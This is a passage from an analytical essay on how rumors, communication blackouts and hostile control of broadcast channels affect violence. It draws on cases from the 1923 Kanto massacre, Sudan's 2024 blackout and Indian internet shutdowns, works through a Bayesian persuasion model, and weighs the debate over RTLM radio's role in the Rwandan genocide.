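The 65% figure also lacks a comparison, because the Commission counted rumors only in places that had disorders. If hostile rumors also circulated in 65% of equally tense cities that stayed calm, hearing one would not help an official predict a riot. If they circulated in only 13% of those calm cities, they would be five times as common where riots broke out, and worth taking seriously as a warning. Frightening rumors can spread without a riot, as they did in Detroit during the newspaper strike that began later in 1967.

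Rumors among the police and soldiers may have been as dangerous as those in the crowd. Reports of snipers led officers and National Guardsmen in Newark and Detroit to fire into buildings. The Commission found that most of the reported sniping it could explain was gunfire from the police or the Guard. Armed men who expect snipers can easily mistake their colleagues' shots for an attack, and when they return fire, others can make the same mistake.

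The Kanto massacre provides better evidence that rumor can cause violence, because the order of events is clearer. Northwestern Saitama had little earthquake damage to provoke anger, and no Korean had attacked anyone there. Refugees and official notices brought the rumor on about 3 September, most of the killings followed within three days, and they ended around the time that officials withdrew the claim. Without the rumor, villagers probably would not have attacked a police station that week. Old prejudice explains why they believed the rumor about Koreans, but it doesn't explain the timing of the violence, because it existed before the earthquake.

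People also used the rumor as an excuse. Officials meeting on 11 September resolved to investigate crimes by Koreans rigorously. The Justice Ministry found two alleged murders and three alleged woundings, all by unidentified suspects, and no sign of an organized plot. Some newspapers defended the vigilantes by arguing that officials had spread the rumor and tolerated the killings. On 16 September, ten days after officials in Saitama had called the rumors groundless, a military police captain murdered the anarchist Ōsugi Sakae, his partner and his young nephew. The Cabinet Office chapter describes the captain as using the confusion to act on an old enmity.

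### Rumors that led to little violence

In Saitama, the rumors reached many places where nobody was killed over them. Kasukabe, Satte and Kawaguchi, the three towns that the earthquake damaged most, all had the rumors, but Shinoda and Arai report no killings there, so distress alone doesn't explain who turned violent. People in those towns may have been too busy with rescue and repairs, but a likelier reason for the difference is that the police were moving large groups of Koreans through the northwest, where crowds could find them.

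Individuals sometimes stopped an attack. Two policemen saved Koreans who were being driven toward Honjo by turning them back. In the village of Kami, the fire chief talked a crowd out of attacking 15 Koreans, but that evening the police put them on a truck and sent them back toward the crowds on the road. In Meguro, near Tokyo, a local mayor named Soda refused to hand over his six Korean employees. He reminded the vigilantes that these men bought rice from one of them and used the same bathhouse as others, and he promised to take responsibility if his employees started a fire. The story comes from a collection that the Tokyo city government published a year later. Denawa considers the collection an attempt to make such rescues look typical, since it leaves out the killings by soldiers and police.

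A false alarm in 1978 frightened people but gave them nobody to attack, and it led to no violence. Four days after an earthquake near the Izu Peninsula, Shizuoka prefecture issued a notice about possible aftershocks. People passed it on, mostly through telephone chains, and within two or three hours it had become a rumor that a huge earthquake was coming. Some people may have understood "M6", meaning magnitude 6, as 6 p.m. Residents bought food, and schools sent pupils home. Broadcasters denied the rumor, and the excitement was over by night.

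After the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, rumors spread that foreigners were looting houses and robbing the dead. The police found no surge in crime by foreigners. In 2016, the sociologist Kwak Kihwan surveyed residents of Sendai, the region's largest city. Of the 348 people who replied, 51.6% had heard that foreigners were committing crimes in the disaster area, and 86.2% of those had believed it, or about 44% of all respondents. The true share could be quite different, because fewer than half of the people he wrote to replied, and those who did were recalling what they had believed five years earlier.

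Even so, nothing like the violence of 1923 happened. *Japan's Darker Days* (Adelstein, 2011), written two weeks after the earthquake, describes runs on toilet paper and drinking water but few reports of widespread looting or violence. A hostile rumor was clearly not enough to cause violence on that scale, even when a large part of the population believed it.

The aftermath of Hurricane Helene came closer to violence. The storm hit the mountains of western North Carolina in late September 2024, cutting roads, power and mobile service for days. Rumors spread that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was seizing land, blocking donations and holding back money from survivors. On 12 October, federal workers in Rutherford County were told to leave because armed militiamen in trucks were reportedly hunting FEMA staff. The sheriff's office arrested one man, armed with a rifle and a handgun, who had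 made threats, and concluded that he had acted alone. FEMA briefly stopped going door to door in some areas and met survivors at fixed sites instead.

The report of truckloads of militiamen was therefore also a false rumor, this time among the relief workers. No worker was seriously harmed, but people who needed help had to wait longer or travel for it. Retreating was still reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to flee a reported dam burst before anyone has confirmed it.

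The most important difference from 1923 is probably how officials acted. Japanese authorities in 2011 did not tell local groups to arm themselves against foreigners, and police in the disaster area told people that serious crime was not spreading. In North Carolina, some national politicians repeated false claims about FEMA, but county officials contradicted them and the sheriff arrested the man who had made threats, so anyone thinking of joining him could see that the local authorities would not approve. In 1923 the Home Ministry, the prefecture and the village office all repeated the accusation, and soldiers acted on it in public.

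FEMA workers were also harder to attack than Koreans had been in 1923. They had vehicles, radios and somewhere else to go, whereas Koreans had to pass a checkpoint at nearly every village, and even police custody did not protect them. In 2011, soldiers and rescue teams arrived in large numbers to bring food and search for survivors, so people had less reason to think they had to defend themselves. In 1923, the worst looting took place in Yokohama and a few other towns where hardly any public help arrived in the first days.

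These comparisons can't show which difference mattered most, because the disasters took place in different countries or almost a century apart. Vigilantes can also appear in modern democracies. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, white residents of one New Orleans neighborhood barricaded their streets against looters and shot several Black men.

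## What happens when communication is cut

When a town loses its phones and internet, people can't check what they hear, organize help, or organize attacks. The first two losses tend to make violence more likely. A family that hears of armed men on the road can't call a cousin in the next village to ask whether it is true, and can't call the police if somebody attacks them. The third loss may make violence less likely, because attackers need to agree on a time and place. Losing communication can therefore increase or reduce violence, and most studies measure only the overall result.

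The evidence in these studies comes from a newspaper strike, a gag order, a war, the spread of mobile phones into new areas, and deliberate network shutdowns by governments. Hardly any of the studies examine an infrastructure failure.

### Rumors without newspapers or official news

A strike closed both of Detroit's daily newspapers from mid-November 1967 until the following August. It began four months after a riot in which 43 people died. Over the winter, white residents heard rumors that Black Detroiters were planning to attack the suburbs, and Black residents heard rumors that white people were arming to attack them. Press reports described people of both races buying guns and women in the suburb of Dearborn learning to shoot. Mayor Jerome Cavanagh appealed for calm, and the city set up a rumor control center.

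The case for blaming these rumors on the missing newspapers is weak, though people often make it. Radio and television kept broadcasting and the telephones worked, so people could still check a story. The July riot alone gave people reason to buy guns, and handgun sales were climbing across the United States then, including in cities with newspapers. The newspapers might also have spread the rumors, as some Japanese papers did in 1923. And a printed denial could not have undone the part of the rumor that was becoming true. Once white residents were buying guns, their Black neighbors had a reason to do the same, which is the trap that Barry Posen described. Even so, no race war followed. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, Detroit had some disorder and a curfew, but far less violence than in the previous July.

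In June 2014, kidnappers seized three Israeli teenagers in the West Bank, and a military gag order kept the details out of the media. Phones still worked, and rumors spread on WhatsApp during the search. Tomer Simon and colleagues studied those rumors, and Simon (2026) summarizes their findings in *The Crowd in the Machine*, a paper that mainly compares disaster crowds with groups of AI agents. People got around the gag order by messaging one another, unverified claims spread faster than anyone could check them, and no authority corrected them. When officials are trying to keep details secret, denying only the false rumors can reveal which ones are true.

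Searchers found the teenagers' bodies on 30 June. Two days later, Israelis abducted and murdered a Palestinian teenager, Mohammed Abu Khdeir, in revenge. The deaths had been confirmed by then, so this case doesn't show that the rumors led to violence.

### Sudan's blackout of 2024

Losing communication can do great harm even if nobody believes anything false. In early February 2024, nearly ten months into the war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), Sudan's three main mobile operators went offline within days of one another. Many reports blamed the RSF, which held the part of Khartoum where the operators had their data centers. Some army-held areas got service back within weeks, but much of Darfur and Khartoum stayed offline for months.

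Many Sudanese depended on the network to get food. Fighting had closed banks and made cash scarce, so people paid for food through Bankak, a mobile banking app, often with money from relatives abroad. Volunteer groups called Emergency Response Rooms ran community kitchens in besieged neighborhoods and received donations through the same app. When the network stopped, kitchens could not receive money or pay suppliers, and many closed. A kitchen that buys each day's food with the previous day's transfers runs out almost at once, even if nearby markets still have food to sell.

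It is hard to say how much hunger the blackout added, because the war had already disrupted farming and transport and blocked aid. But it is clear how the loss of the network led kitchens to close, and rumor played no part in it. Some people paid by the hour to get online through Starlink terminals, often to RSF fighters. This let an armed group decide who could call to ask for money.

A country at peace can have the same weakness. Human Rights Watch reported in *India* (2023) that internet shutdowns there impaired essential activities and hurt poor people in particular. India runs food subsidies and a rural work guarantee partly through online systems, some of which check fingerprints, so during a shutdown a family may be unable to collect grain even when the shop has it.

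Such losses may or may not lead to fighting. Hungry people may rob a warehouse, share what they have, or leave. It is fairly clear that a collapse of payments quickly creates real shortages, which make rumors of shortage easier to believe.

### Phone coverage and violence in Africa and Iraq

If attackers need phones, violence should rise when phones arrive. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, tested this in Africa, where for many people a mobile phone was the first way to talk to anyone far away. They divided the continent into 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across, and recorded which had mobile coverage in 2007 (about 37%) and which had a deadly conflict event in 2008 (3.3%).

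Phone companies build where people and money are, and conflict also varies with both, so simply comparing places with and without coverage would mislead. Pierskalla and Hollenbach used three methods to address this. First, they adjusted for population, income, distance from the capital, past conflict and other factors. Second, they used differences between countries in how well regulators worked and how much phone companies competed, which affect where coverage goes but, they assumed, don't affect conflict directly. Third, they followed the same grid squares over three years. Coverage was associated with more violence under all three methods.

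*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) reports an effect of about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a rise of roughly 15% to 30% over the average of 3.3%.

Shapiro and Weidmann studied Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found the opposite. Using tower data from Zain, the largest mobile company there, they compared attacks before and after each tower went live with attacks in other areas over the same period. Where a tower brought substantial new coverage, violence fell by about 40% of the average level in such areas. Where a tower only added capacity to an area that already had a signal, roadside bombings didn't show the same drop. This difference makes it less likely that violence fell because Zain chose to build in places that were already calming down, since it should then have fallen around both kinds of tower.

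Their explanation is that many Iraqis disliked the insurgents but were afraid to be seen talking to soldiers, and mobile phones let them report bombs in private. Soldiers could also track insurgents through their calls. Phones also helped insurgents coordinate and set off bombs remotely, but in Iraq this mattered less than the tips and the tracking.

Insurgents have disagreed about who gains from phone service. The Taliban attacked towers in Afghanistan and ordered companies to turn them off at night so that villagers couldn't phone in tips. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in India also attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies for not maintaining theirs well enough. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, phone service hurt the Iraqi insurgents overall, even though they wanted it maintained.

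The African and Iraqi results could both be correct. A tip reduces violence only if someone answers the phone and can act on it. In Iraq, a well-equipped army advertised tip lines on billboards, whereas many African governments had little ability to use such information. Pierskalla and Hollenbach similarly argue that African states would find it hard to copy the Iraqi approach.

The African result may also partly reflect better reporting, because its conflict data came largely from news reports and reporters hear about a killing more easily when witnesses have phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that they counted only events with at least one death, which the press is less likely to miss. They also found the link weaker far from the capital, where missing reports should have made it look stronger. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that reporting accounts for all of the effect but think the true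 effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. Weidmann later compared news-based records with military ones in Afghanistan and found that the press caught more of the violence where phones worked, which justifies some caution about the African figure. The Iraqi attack records came from US-led forces, who logged attacks whether or not journalists heard about them.

Neither study looks at what happens when people lose phones they have come to rely on. If a collapse cuts off the tip lines and overwhelms the police, the protection that phones gave Iraqis disappears. Losing the network should hinder an organized armed group more than a mob. Insurgents planning an ambush across several valleys would be worse off without phones, but the crowd that killed prisoners at Honjo in 1923 didn't need them, since its members could see and hear one another. Pierskalla and Hollenbach expect phones to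 matter most to rural fighters who operate far apart, and less to people in a dense city, who have other ways of organizing.

### Shutdowns in Egypt, India and Syria

Egypt's government cut internet and mobile service across the country in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protest. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, compares events minute by minute on that day and on 25 January, when the protests began. Until the cut, the protests in Cairo had been concentrated in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th they broke out all over the city, and by 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police and the government had called in the army. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

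In an earlier paper, Hassanpour gave three reasons why the cut might have backfired. It alerted people who had been ignoring the protests, it made people go outside to find out what was happening, and it left each neighborhood to organize its own protest. Slee (2011) describes the paper's mathematics as a version of Granovetter's threshold model in which people respond only to those they are connected to.

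A simple version shows how a cut can have opposite effects on different people. Suppose that one person in ten is protesting, and protesters are spread evenly through the city. A cautious man will join only if at least 40% of the people he can observe are out. While his phone shows him 100 acquaintances, about ten of them are protesting, so he stays home. After the cut, he can observe only his five nearest neighbors. The chance that at least two of the five are protesting is

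1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

so in about one case in twelve he joins. A bolder man needs only 5%. With 100 acquaintances in view, he is about 98% likely to see enough protesters. With five neighbors, he needs to see just one, but the chance of that is only

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Cutting communication brings some cautious people out to protest and keeps many bold ones at home, so whether the crowd grows depends on how many of each live in the city. Turnout also varies more from street to street, because people on one street may see two protesters while people on the next see none.

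The timing of the Egyptian shutdown makes its effect on the protests hard to isolate. Organizers had called for mass protests after midday prayers on Friday 28 January, and the government cut the networks because it knew of the plan. Friday prayers bring people together at mosques in every part of Cairo, so the protests might have spread across the city even with every phone working. Hassanpour's account shows that the shutdown failed to stop the protests, but not that it made them larger.

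Rydzak (2020) also describes shutdowns backfiring in Africa, with results that depended on how connected people were and how well organized protesters were beforehand.

India offers many more cases, since its state governments have ordered about half of the world's known shutdowns. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that shutdowns there were much more strongly associated with increases in violent protest than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that some people turn to violence when they can't coordinate, because they can throw stones without the planning a peaceful march requires. However, peaceful protest increased when the state used violence during a shutdown, which fits this explanation less well.

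Officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble, so shutdowns and riots would be linked even if shutdowns had no effect. *Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary draft, addresses this problem using data from India. Indian officials cut the internet by district, but long-range towers in a neighboring district sometimes accidentally keep part of the blocked area online. The paper compares 102 subdistricts that kept a signal this way with 128 adjacent ones that lost theirs. The same order covered both groups, for the same reason, and they had similar numbers of riots before the shutdown.

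In the week after the shutdown, the average number of riots per subdistrict fell by 0.46 in areas that still had a signal, but by only about 0.21 where the internet actually went off. The difference, roughly one extra riot for every four subdistricts, is the estimated effect of the cut. Because riots decline after a shutdown, an official could sincerely believe that shutdowns work, even though riots decline less than they would have without one. Peaceful protests and armed battles, which need more coordination, showed no detectable change.

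The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% range is 0.03 to 0.47 extra riots, and the range includes zero under a stricter calculation that allows for repeated observations of the same places. The sample covers only subdistricts with some protest or riot around the time of the shutdown, which could distort the comparison if the shutdown affected where protests or riots occurred. It also leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, which had the longest and most frequent shutdowns. Schiller found riots in more places after a shutdown, as Hassanpour would predict, but thinks this reflects more rioting in general, because protests didn't spread in the same way.

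In Syria, the government committed most of the violence associated with internet shutdowns. Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared daily records of people killed by government forces with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. The statistical model gives more weight to recent days, so it measures increases against the recent level of killings. Kelberg, in *War in the age of the smartphone*, reports the results as a 26.3% rise in killings on the day before an outage and an 8.6% rise during it. Kelberg also gives an increase of almost 47% for a "time window" of unspecified length.

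The outages can't have caused the rise in killings on the day before they began. Gohdes concludes that the army cut the internet as part of larger offensives, to stop rebels from coordinating and from using their phones to find targets. To check that the pattern wasn't a coincidence, she moved each outage up to 30 days earlier or later in the data, and the effect disappeared. In an interview with EFF, a digital rights group, she said she would not argue that the shutdowns directly caused the violence. Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* describes her later work, which found that the government killed more selectively where it allowed internet access, because it could spy on people and pick out individuals. Where it restricted access, it relied more on shelling and bombing and killed more indiscriminately.

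Gohdes also tested whether the government used outages to hide killings. This means estimating deaths that nobody recorded, which researchers do by comparing separate lists of the dead. If one list has 60 names, another has 50, and 30 names appear on both, the estimated total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different names, so about 20 deaths are missing from both. Gohdes found no sign that the missing share grew during outages. But if an outage hid the same deaths from every list, the lists would still overlap well and the method's estimate would be too low. Iran's 2019 shutdown did hide deaths for a time. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* reports that early counts of protesters killed during the shutdown were far too low.

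### Why a shutdown differs from a failure

Governments cut networks when they expect unrest or are about to use force. Suppose officials expect riots in ten of 100 towns and cut the internet in those ten. Riots break out in six of those towns and in nine of the other 90. The riot rate is then 60% in towns with a shutdown and 10% elsewhere, even if the shutdowns had no effect. Infrastructure failures rarely happen when unrest is expected or a government is about to use force. The Iberian grid, for example, collapsed on an ordinary Monday, when no conflict was expected in Spain or Portugal.

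Recent work makes this problem look worse. In *Strategic disruptions*, Miner (2025) counts 1,118 shutdowns in 77 countries since 2016 and finds that India's fit a pattern of targeting political opponents rather than responding evenly to threats. If so, shutdowns happen in places that already resent the government, and adjusting for past violence won't remove the bias. Some shutdowns are openly preventive, as when police suspended mobile internet around protest sites in Delhi, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP protests meet internet shutdowns and pervasive surveillance*. Access Now's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* attributes 125 of the 313 shutdowns it documented in 2025, or about 40%, to conflict.

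Wartime outages aren't random either, even when damaged equipment causes them. Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Interdependence*, used daily, local records of internet outages in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 and found that disruption became less likely as battlefield constraints increased. They argue that armies manage the networks both sides depend on rather than simply destroying them.

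Deliberate shutdowns differ from accidental failures in more than timing. A government that switches off the public's phones keeps its own radios, which is why a shutdown could help the Syrian army. After a grid failure the police may be cut off too, so the government may not have that advantage, but a militia with its own radios and generators might. People may also riot because they are angry at officials for ordering a shutdown. After an accident, they would have this grievance only if they believed a rumor that an official had caused it on purpose. Schiller found that fewer than 0.5% of protest descriptions mentioned the shutdown, so this anger may matter little, or reporters may not have recorded it. Finally, most Indian shutdowns stop only mobile internet, so people can still call each other and have light, water and open shops. A long power failure would take all of these away, so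 Sudan is a better guide to its effects than India.

Accidental outages would provide a fairer test. The Syrian outage of November 2012 may have been an accident. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, said that American hackers caused it while trying to break into Syrian networks. Gohdes got similar results after excluding it, but a single outage is too little to show what accidents do. Lightning offers more cases, because it damages equipment and slows the building of phone networks where storms are frequent. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei used this to study Africa and found that mobile phones increased protest during economic downturns. Their study measures protest, not killing, and it covers places that got phones late, whereas a collapse takes phones away from people who depend on them. A direct test would need records of violence from an accidental outage lasting weeks,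 kept by people who could count the dead without a network.

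## What happens when a hostile party controls the channel

When a hostile party chooses what a channel carries, the channel's influence depends mostly on how much its audience knows about who is speaking.

### When people know the sender's aims

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can change what a fully rational person does even when she knows he is trying to manipulate her. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the findings honestly. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor gets her to convict 60% of defendants.

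The same numbers can describe a town below a damaged dam. Suppose that on any rainy evening there is a 30% chance that the dam is about to fail, and that residents flee if they think the chance is at least 50%. That threshold means they consider fleeing for nothing as bad a mistake as staying for a flood. A family by the river would have a much lower threshold and would leave at 30%. If the residents receive no messages, they know only that the chance is 30%, so nobody flees. An honest channel warns them exactly when the dam is about to fail, so they flee on 30% of rainy evenings and are right every time.

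Now suppose that a hostile operator wants the town empty so that it can loot the houses. It always warns people when the dam is failing, and it also warns them on a share s of the evenings when the dam is sound. The residents know this. When they hear a warning, the chance that the dam really is failing is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7s)

They flee only if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.3 + 0.7s to be no more than 0.6. The largest s that meets this condition is 3/7. People then flee on

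0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

or 60% of evenings, twice as often as with an honest channel.

No other policy can make residents flee more often if they know which policy is in use. Their estimates of the chance that the dam will fail can vary from evening to evening but must average 30%, because that is how often it fails. If people flee on a share F of evenings and are at least 50% sure of danger each time, then 0.5 × F can't exceed 0.3, so F can't exceed 60%. As long as people would stay home without any news, the maximum share is the initial chance of danger divided by the threshold for fleeing.

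The operator doesn't have to lie to reach this limit. It could sound a siren whenever the water passes a mark set low enough to trigger it on every dangerous evening and on 3/7 of the safe ones. Each siren would correctly indicate that the water had passed the mark. The residents would know the mark was too low, but they would be right to take notice, because the dam would be failing on half of the evenings when the siren sounded.

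The residents are no worse off with the hostile channel than with no channel. They flee when the dam is safe on 30% of evenings, which they consider just as bad as staying home while the dam fails, the mistake they would make equally often without the channel. They are still much worse off than with an honest channel, which would prevent both mistakes.

In this example, people stay home if they hear nothing, so a hostile party that wants them to stay in danger would not need the channel. It would need the channel only if people were inclined to flee. If an earthquake had raised the chance of a dam failure to 60%, everyone who heard nothing would leave. The hostile party could then use the channel to give the all-clear on every safe evening and on just under two thirds of the dangerous ones. People would stay home on nearly 80% of evenings, and the dam would be failing on about half of those.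 Whether a hostile party gains more from shutting a channel down or from taking it over therefore depends on what people would do if they heard nothing.

### When people trust the wrong sender

The 60% figure depends on the operator sticking to a policy that everyone knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can't commit to a policy gains no more than one who can, and may gain less, provided that the audience is rational and understands the sender's strategy. If the operator is free to say anything, it will warn people every evening. Residents who realize this learn nothing from the warnings and stay home, so neither side is better off than if the channel were silent.

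A hostile operator can influence residents much more if they wrongly believe that the channel is honest. The operator warns them every evening, and they leave each time. They leave needlessly on 70% of evenings, so they make more than twice as many mistakes as they would without any warnings.

After a collapse, most people would be somewhere between full trust and none. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes such a case, in which a central bank's report is sometimes honest and sometimes whatever a political leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. In the town below the dam, let c be the probability that residents give to the station still being honest. If it isn't, it warns every evening. When they hear a warning, the chance that the dam is failing is

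0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − c))

This is at least 0.5 when c is at least 4/7, or about 57%. A captured station can therefore empty the town every night even if residents think it is only slightly more likely to be honest than dishonest.

This does not contradict the 60% limit. Suppose that four stations out of seven are honest and three are captured, and nobody can tell them apart. Averaged over all seven towns, people flee on

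4/7 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 1 = 0.6

or 60% of evenings. The limit holds for the average, but in the three towns with a captured station people flee every evening.

Trust falls quickly once people find out that a warning was false. Suppose residents are at first 90% sure that the station is honest, and know that an honest station gives a false alarm on one safe evening in ten. The first warning makes them about 69% sure that the dam is failing, so they leave. When they return and find the dam sound, they are only about 47% sure that the station is honest. A second warning would make them only about 43% sure of danger, so they would stay. After one false warning from a hostile operator, residents would therefore also stay through a true warning if the dam failed the next week.

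This protection works only if people can find out that the warning was false. Residents who had fled to the hills without phones might not learn for days that the dam had held, and in the meantime they might obey several more messages from the same station.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, Hutu extremists took over Rwanda's government after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane. Over the next three months, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that people close to the extremists had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi, whom its presenters called cockroaches. It also broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to attack. For Tutsi listeners, RTLM was plainly a channel under hostile control. Most Hutu listeners regarded it as being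 on their side, although it threatened those who refused to join the attacks.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused. RTLM's founders probably chose their transmitter sites with an audience in mind, so he used Rwanda's hills to get a fairer comparison. A ridge can block an FM signal from one village while the next village receives it clearly. Using topographic maps and broadcast engineering software, he calculated what share of each village could receive RTLM. He then compared villages within the same commune, a district of about ten villages, adjusting for their distance from the transmitter and for how high and hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on which hills happen to block the signal.

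To measure participation, he counted the people whom Rwanda's community courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages. Full reception was associated with 62% to 69% more prosecutions than no reception. Few villages had close to full reception, and the share of a village's area with reception typically differed by about 23 percentage points between villages. An increase of that size was associated with 12% to 13% more prosecutions.

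Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no detectable link with prosecutions, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to a radio signal. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of killing, because a village where more Tutsi died had fewer witnesses left. But a later household survey also found higher mortality where RTLM reception was better, mainly among sons, which is consistent with the killers' known targeting of males.

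RTLM also seems to have increased violence in places where people could not hear it. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbors within ten kilometers had good reception, while reception in villages farther away made no difference. Interviews with killers suggest that militia members who had heard the broadcasts traveled to nearby villages, led attacks there and pressured local men to join. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread for killings by people outside the militias.

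He then used these estimates to calculate what would have happened without the station:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Militia | about 77,000 | 29.0% |
| Individual | about 433,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | about 510,000 | 9.9% |

The total comes to about 51,000 people. About 16,000 of the 22,000 people in the militia share are attributed to the effect on neighboring villages, the least precise part of the calculation. The lower end of the 95% range for that effect is about a quarter of the central estimate. Yanagizawa-Drott also suggests that RTLM may have caused around 50,000 deaths, but he calls the assumption behind this figure speculative because there are no reliable death counts for each village.

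### How much the radio mattered

Other researchers doubt that RTLM's effect was this large. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus summarizes his 2007 research, which challenged a stronger claim, the popular belief that Rwandans heard orders on the radio and went out to kill. He makes three main objections to that belief.

The genocide happened across Rwanda, but the radio station RTLM probably could not reach much of the country. This is a good argument against treating the radio as the main cause, but it does not undermine the work of Yanagizawa-Drott, who compares areas with and without coverage and attributes only a tenth of the violence to the station. Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus disagree about the station's transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott, using government data, puts a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Straus cites a technician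 who testified at the international tribunal for Rwanda that the one on Mount Muhe was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's map of reception is wrong in many villages.

Straus's point about timing is harder to judge. Most of the killing took place in April and early May, whereas the most violent broadcasts that survive date from mid-May onward. But he had transcripts of only 34 broadcasts. Four came from the first month and 11 had no date, so the early broadcasts may have been worse than they appear. Even a milder broadcast could encourage killing if it made clear that nobody would punish the killers.

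Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. When he asked whether the radio had led them to take part in attacks, about 85% of those who answered said no. Nobody named it as their most important reason. They mostly described being recruited in person by officials, local leaders or groups of violent men. Prisoners may not tell the truth about their motives, but few blamed the radio, which would have been an easy excuse.

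These answers conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's findings than they first appear to. About 15% said the radio had led them to attack, and those men tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have led others. If a listener formed a gang by going from house to house, his recruits could truthfully say that a neighbor, not the radio, had brought them into it. Straus accepts that RTLM set off some attacks, helped hardliners coordinate and showed people who was in charge. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, commenting on an early draft of the village study, points out that such a study can't disprove Straus's main argument, which is that broadcasts mattered only because of the violence and politics around them. All the villages compared were in Rwanda during the civil war, so the study can't show what RTLM would have done in peacetime.

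Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, challenges the village study. He worked for FIRE, an American free-speech group, which may have inclined him to doubt that speech causes violence, but his argument deserves an answer. He points out that being able to receive a station is different from listening to it. Rwandans carried radios to work, often on hillsides with better reception than at home, and listened together in bars and at neighbors' houses. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down to tell people what he had heard. The reception map would classify most of his audience as unable to hear RTLM.

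If people in villages with poor reception often heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would usually understate RTLM's effect, because it counts partly exposed villages as unexposed. Danning's objection would lower the estimate only if the errors followed a pattern that also affected violence. He suggests one possible pattern, that terrain influenced whether families lived on slopes or in valleys, but he does not show that it did.

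Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps predict how many people took part. He fitted the model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this with many random splits. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it. Reception is therefore of little use for predicting which villages had the most participants, but this is weak evidence that RTLM had no effect. Participation varied enormously between villages for other reasons, so a factor that typically changes it by 12% or 13% can easily be hard to detect. The test also concerns reception in the village itself, whereas most of the estimated effect on militias came from neighboring villages.

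Danning cites another result that should lower confidence somewhat. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analyzed the same reception data by commune instead of by village and found no significant link with the level of killing. Comparing communes is less precise, because it averages out the hill-by-hill differences that make the village study persuasive. But if RTLM's effect spread strongly to neighboring villages, one might expect to see some of it at the commune level. She had found in an earlier study that violence began sooner in communes with better reception, which also counts against Straus's argument about timing.

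RTLM's broadcasts probably increased the violence, but the evidence can't establish whether they caused a tenth of it or much less. Nobody in this debate has good evidence that they were the main cause.

The United Nations commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, asked other countries to jam the station. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of concern for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, having no station would have been much better than having this one, but his calculation assumes that nothing would have replaced its broadcasts. The extremists also had the army, the militias and local officials, who could spread the same message in person, as officials and messengers did in Japan in 1923 alongside the Home Ministry's wireless warning.

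### Broadcasts that persuaded rebels to leave

Radio can also reduce violence. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began in Uganda, attacked villages across central Africa for years and abducted many of its fighters as children. FM stations in the region broadcast messages urging the fighters to desert and go home. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) also used terrain to compare places that could hear the messages with similar places that could not. It followed the same places over time as coverage changed, which the Rwandan data did not allow. Places that could hear the messages had more desertions and fewer deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces.

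The broadcasts had a harmful side effect. An early version of *The Reach of Radio* reports that the LRA looted more to survive after it lost fighters. The messages were also more effective when cotton prices were high and less effective when peanut prices were high, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The researchers could not establish why. One possibility is that high peanut prices make staying in the bush more rewarding, because rebels can steal and eat peanuts, while cotton offers paid work to those who leave.

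The LRA's commanders regarded these stations as hostile. Their fighters had reason to be suspicious too, because a promise of safety could be a trap. But the messages offered many fighters something they already wanted. Former rebels also often spoke on such programs, so men in the bush could recognize the voice of someone who had deserted and survived. The senders wanted to break up the LRA, but they were not hostile to the individual fighters listening.

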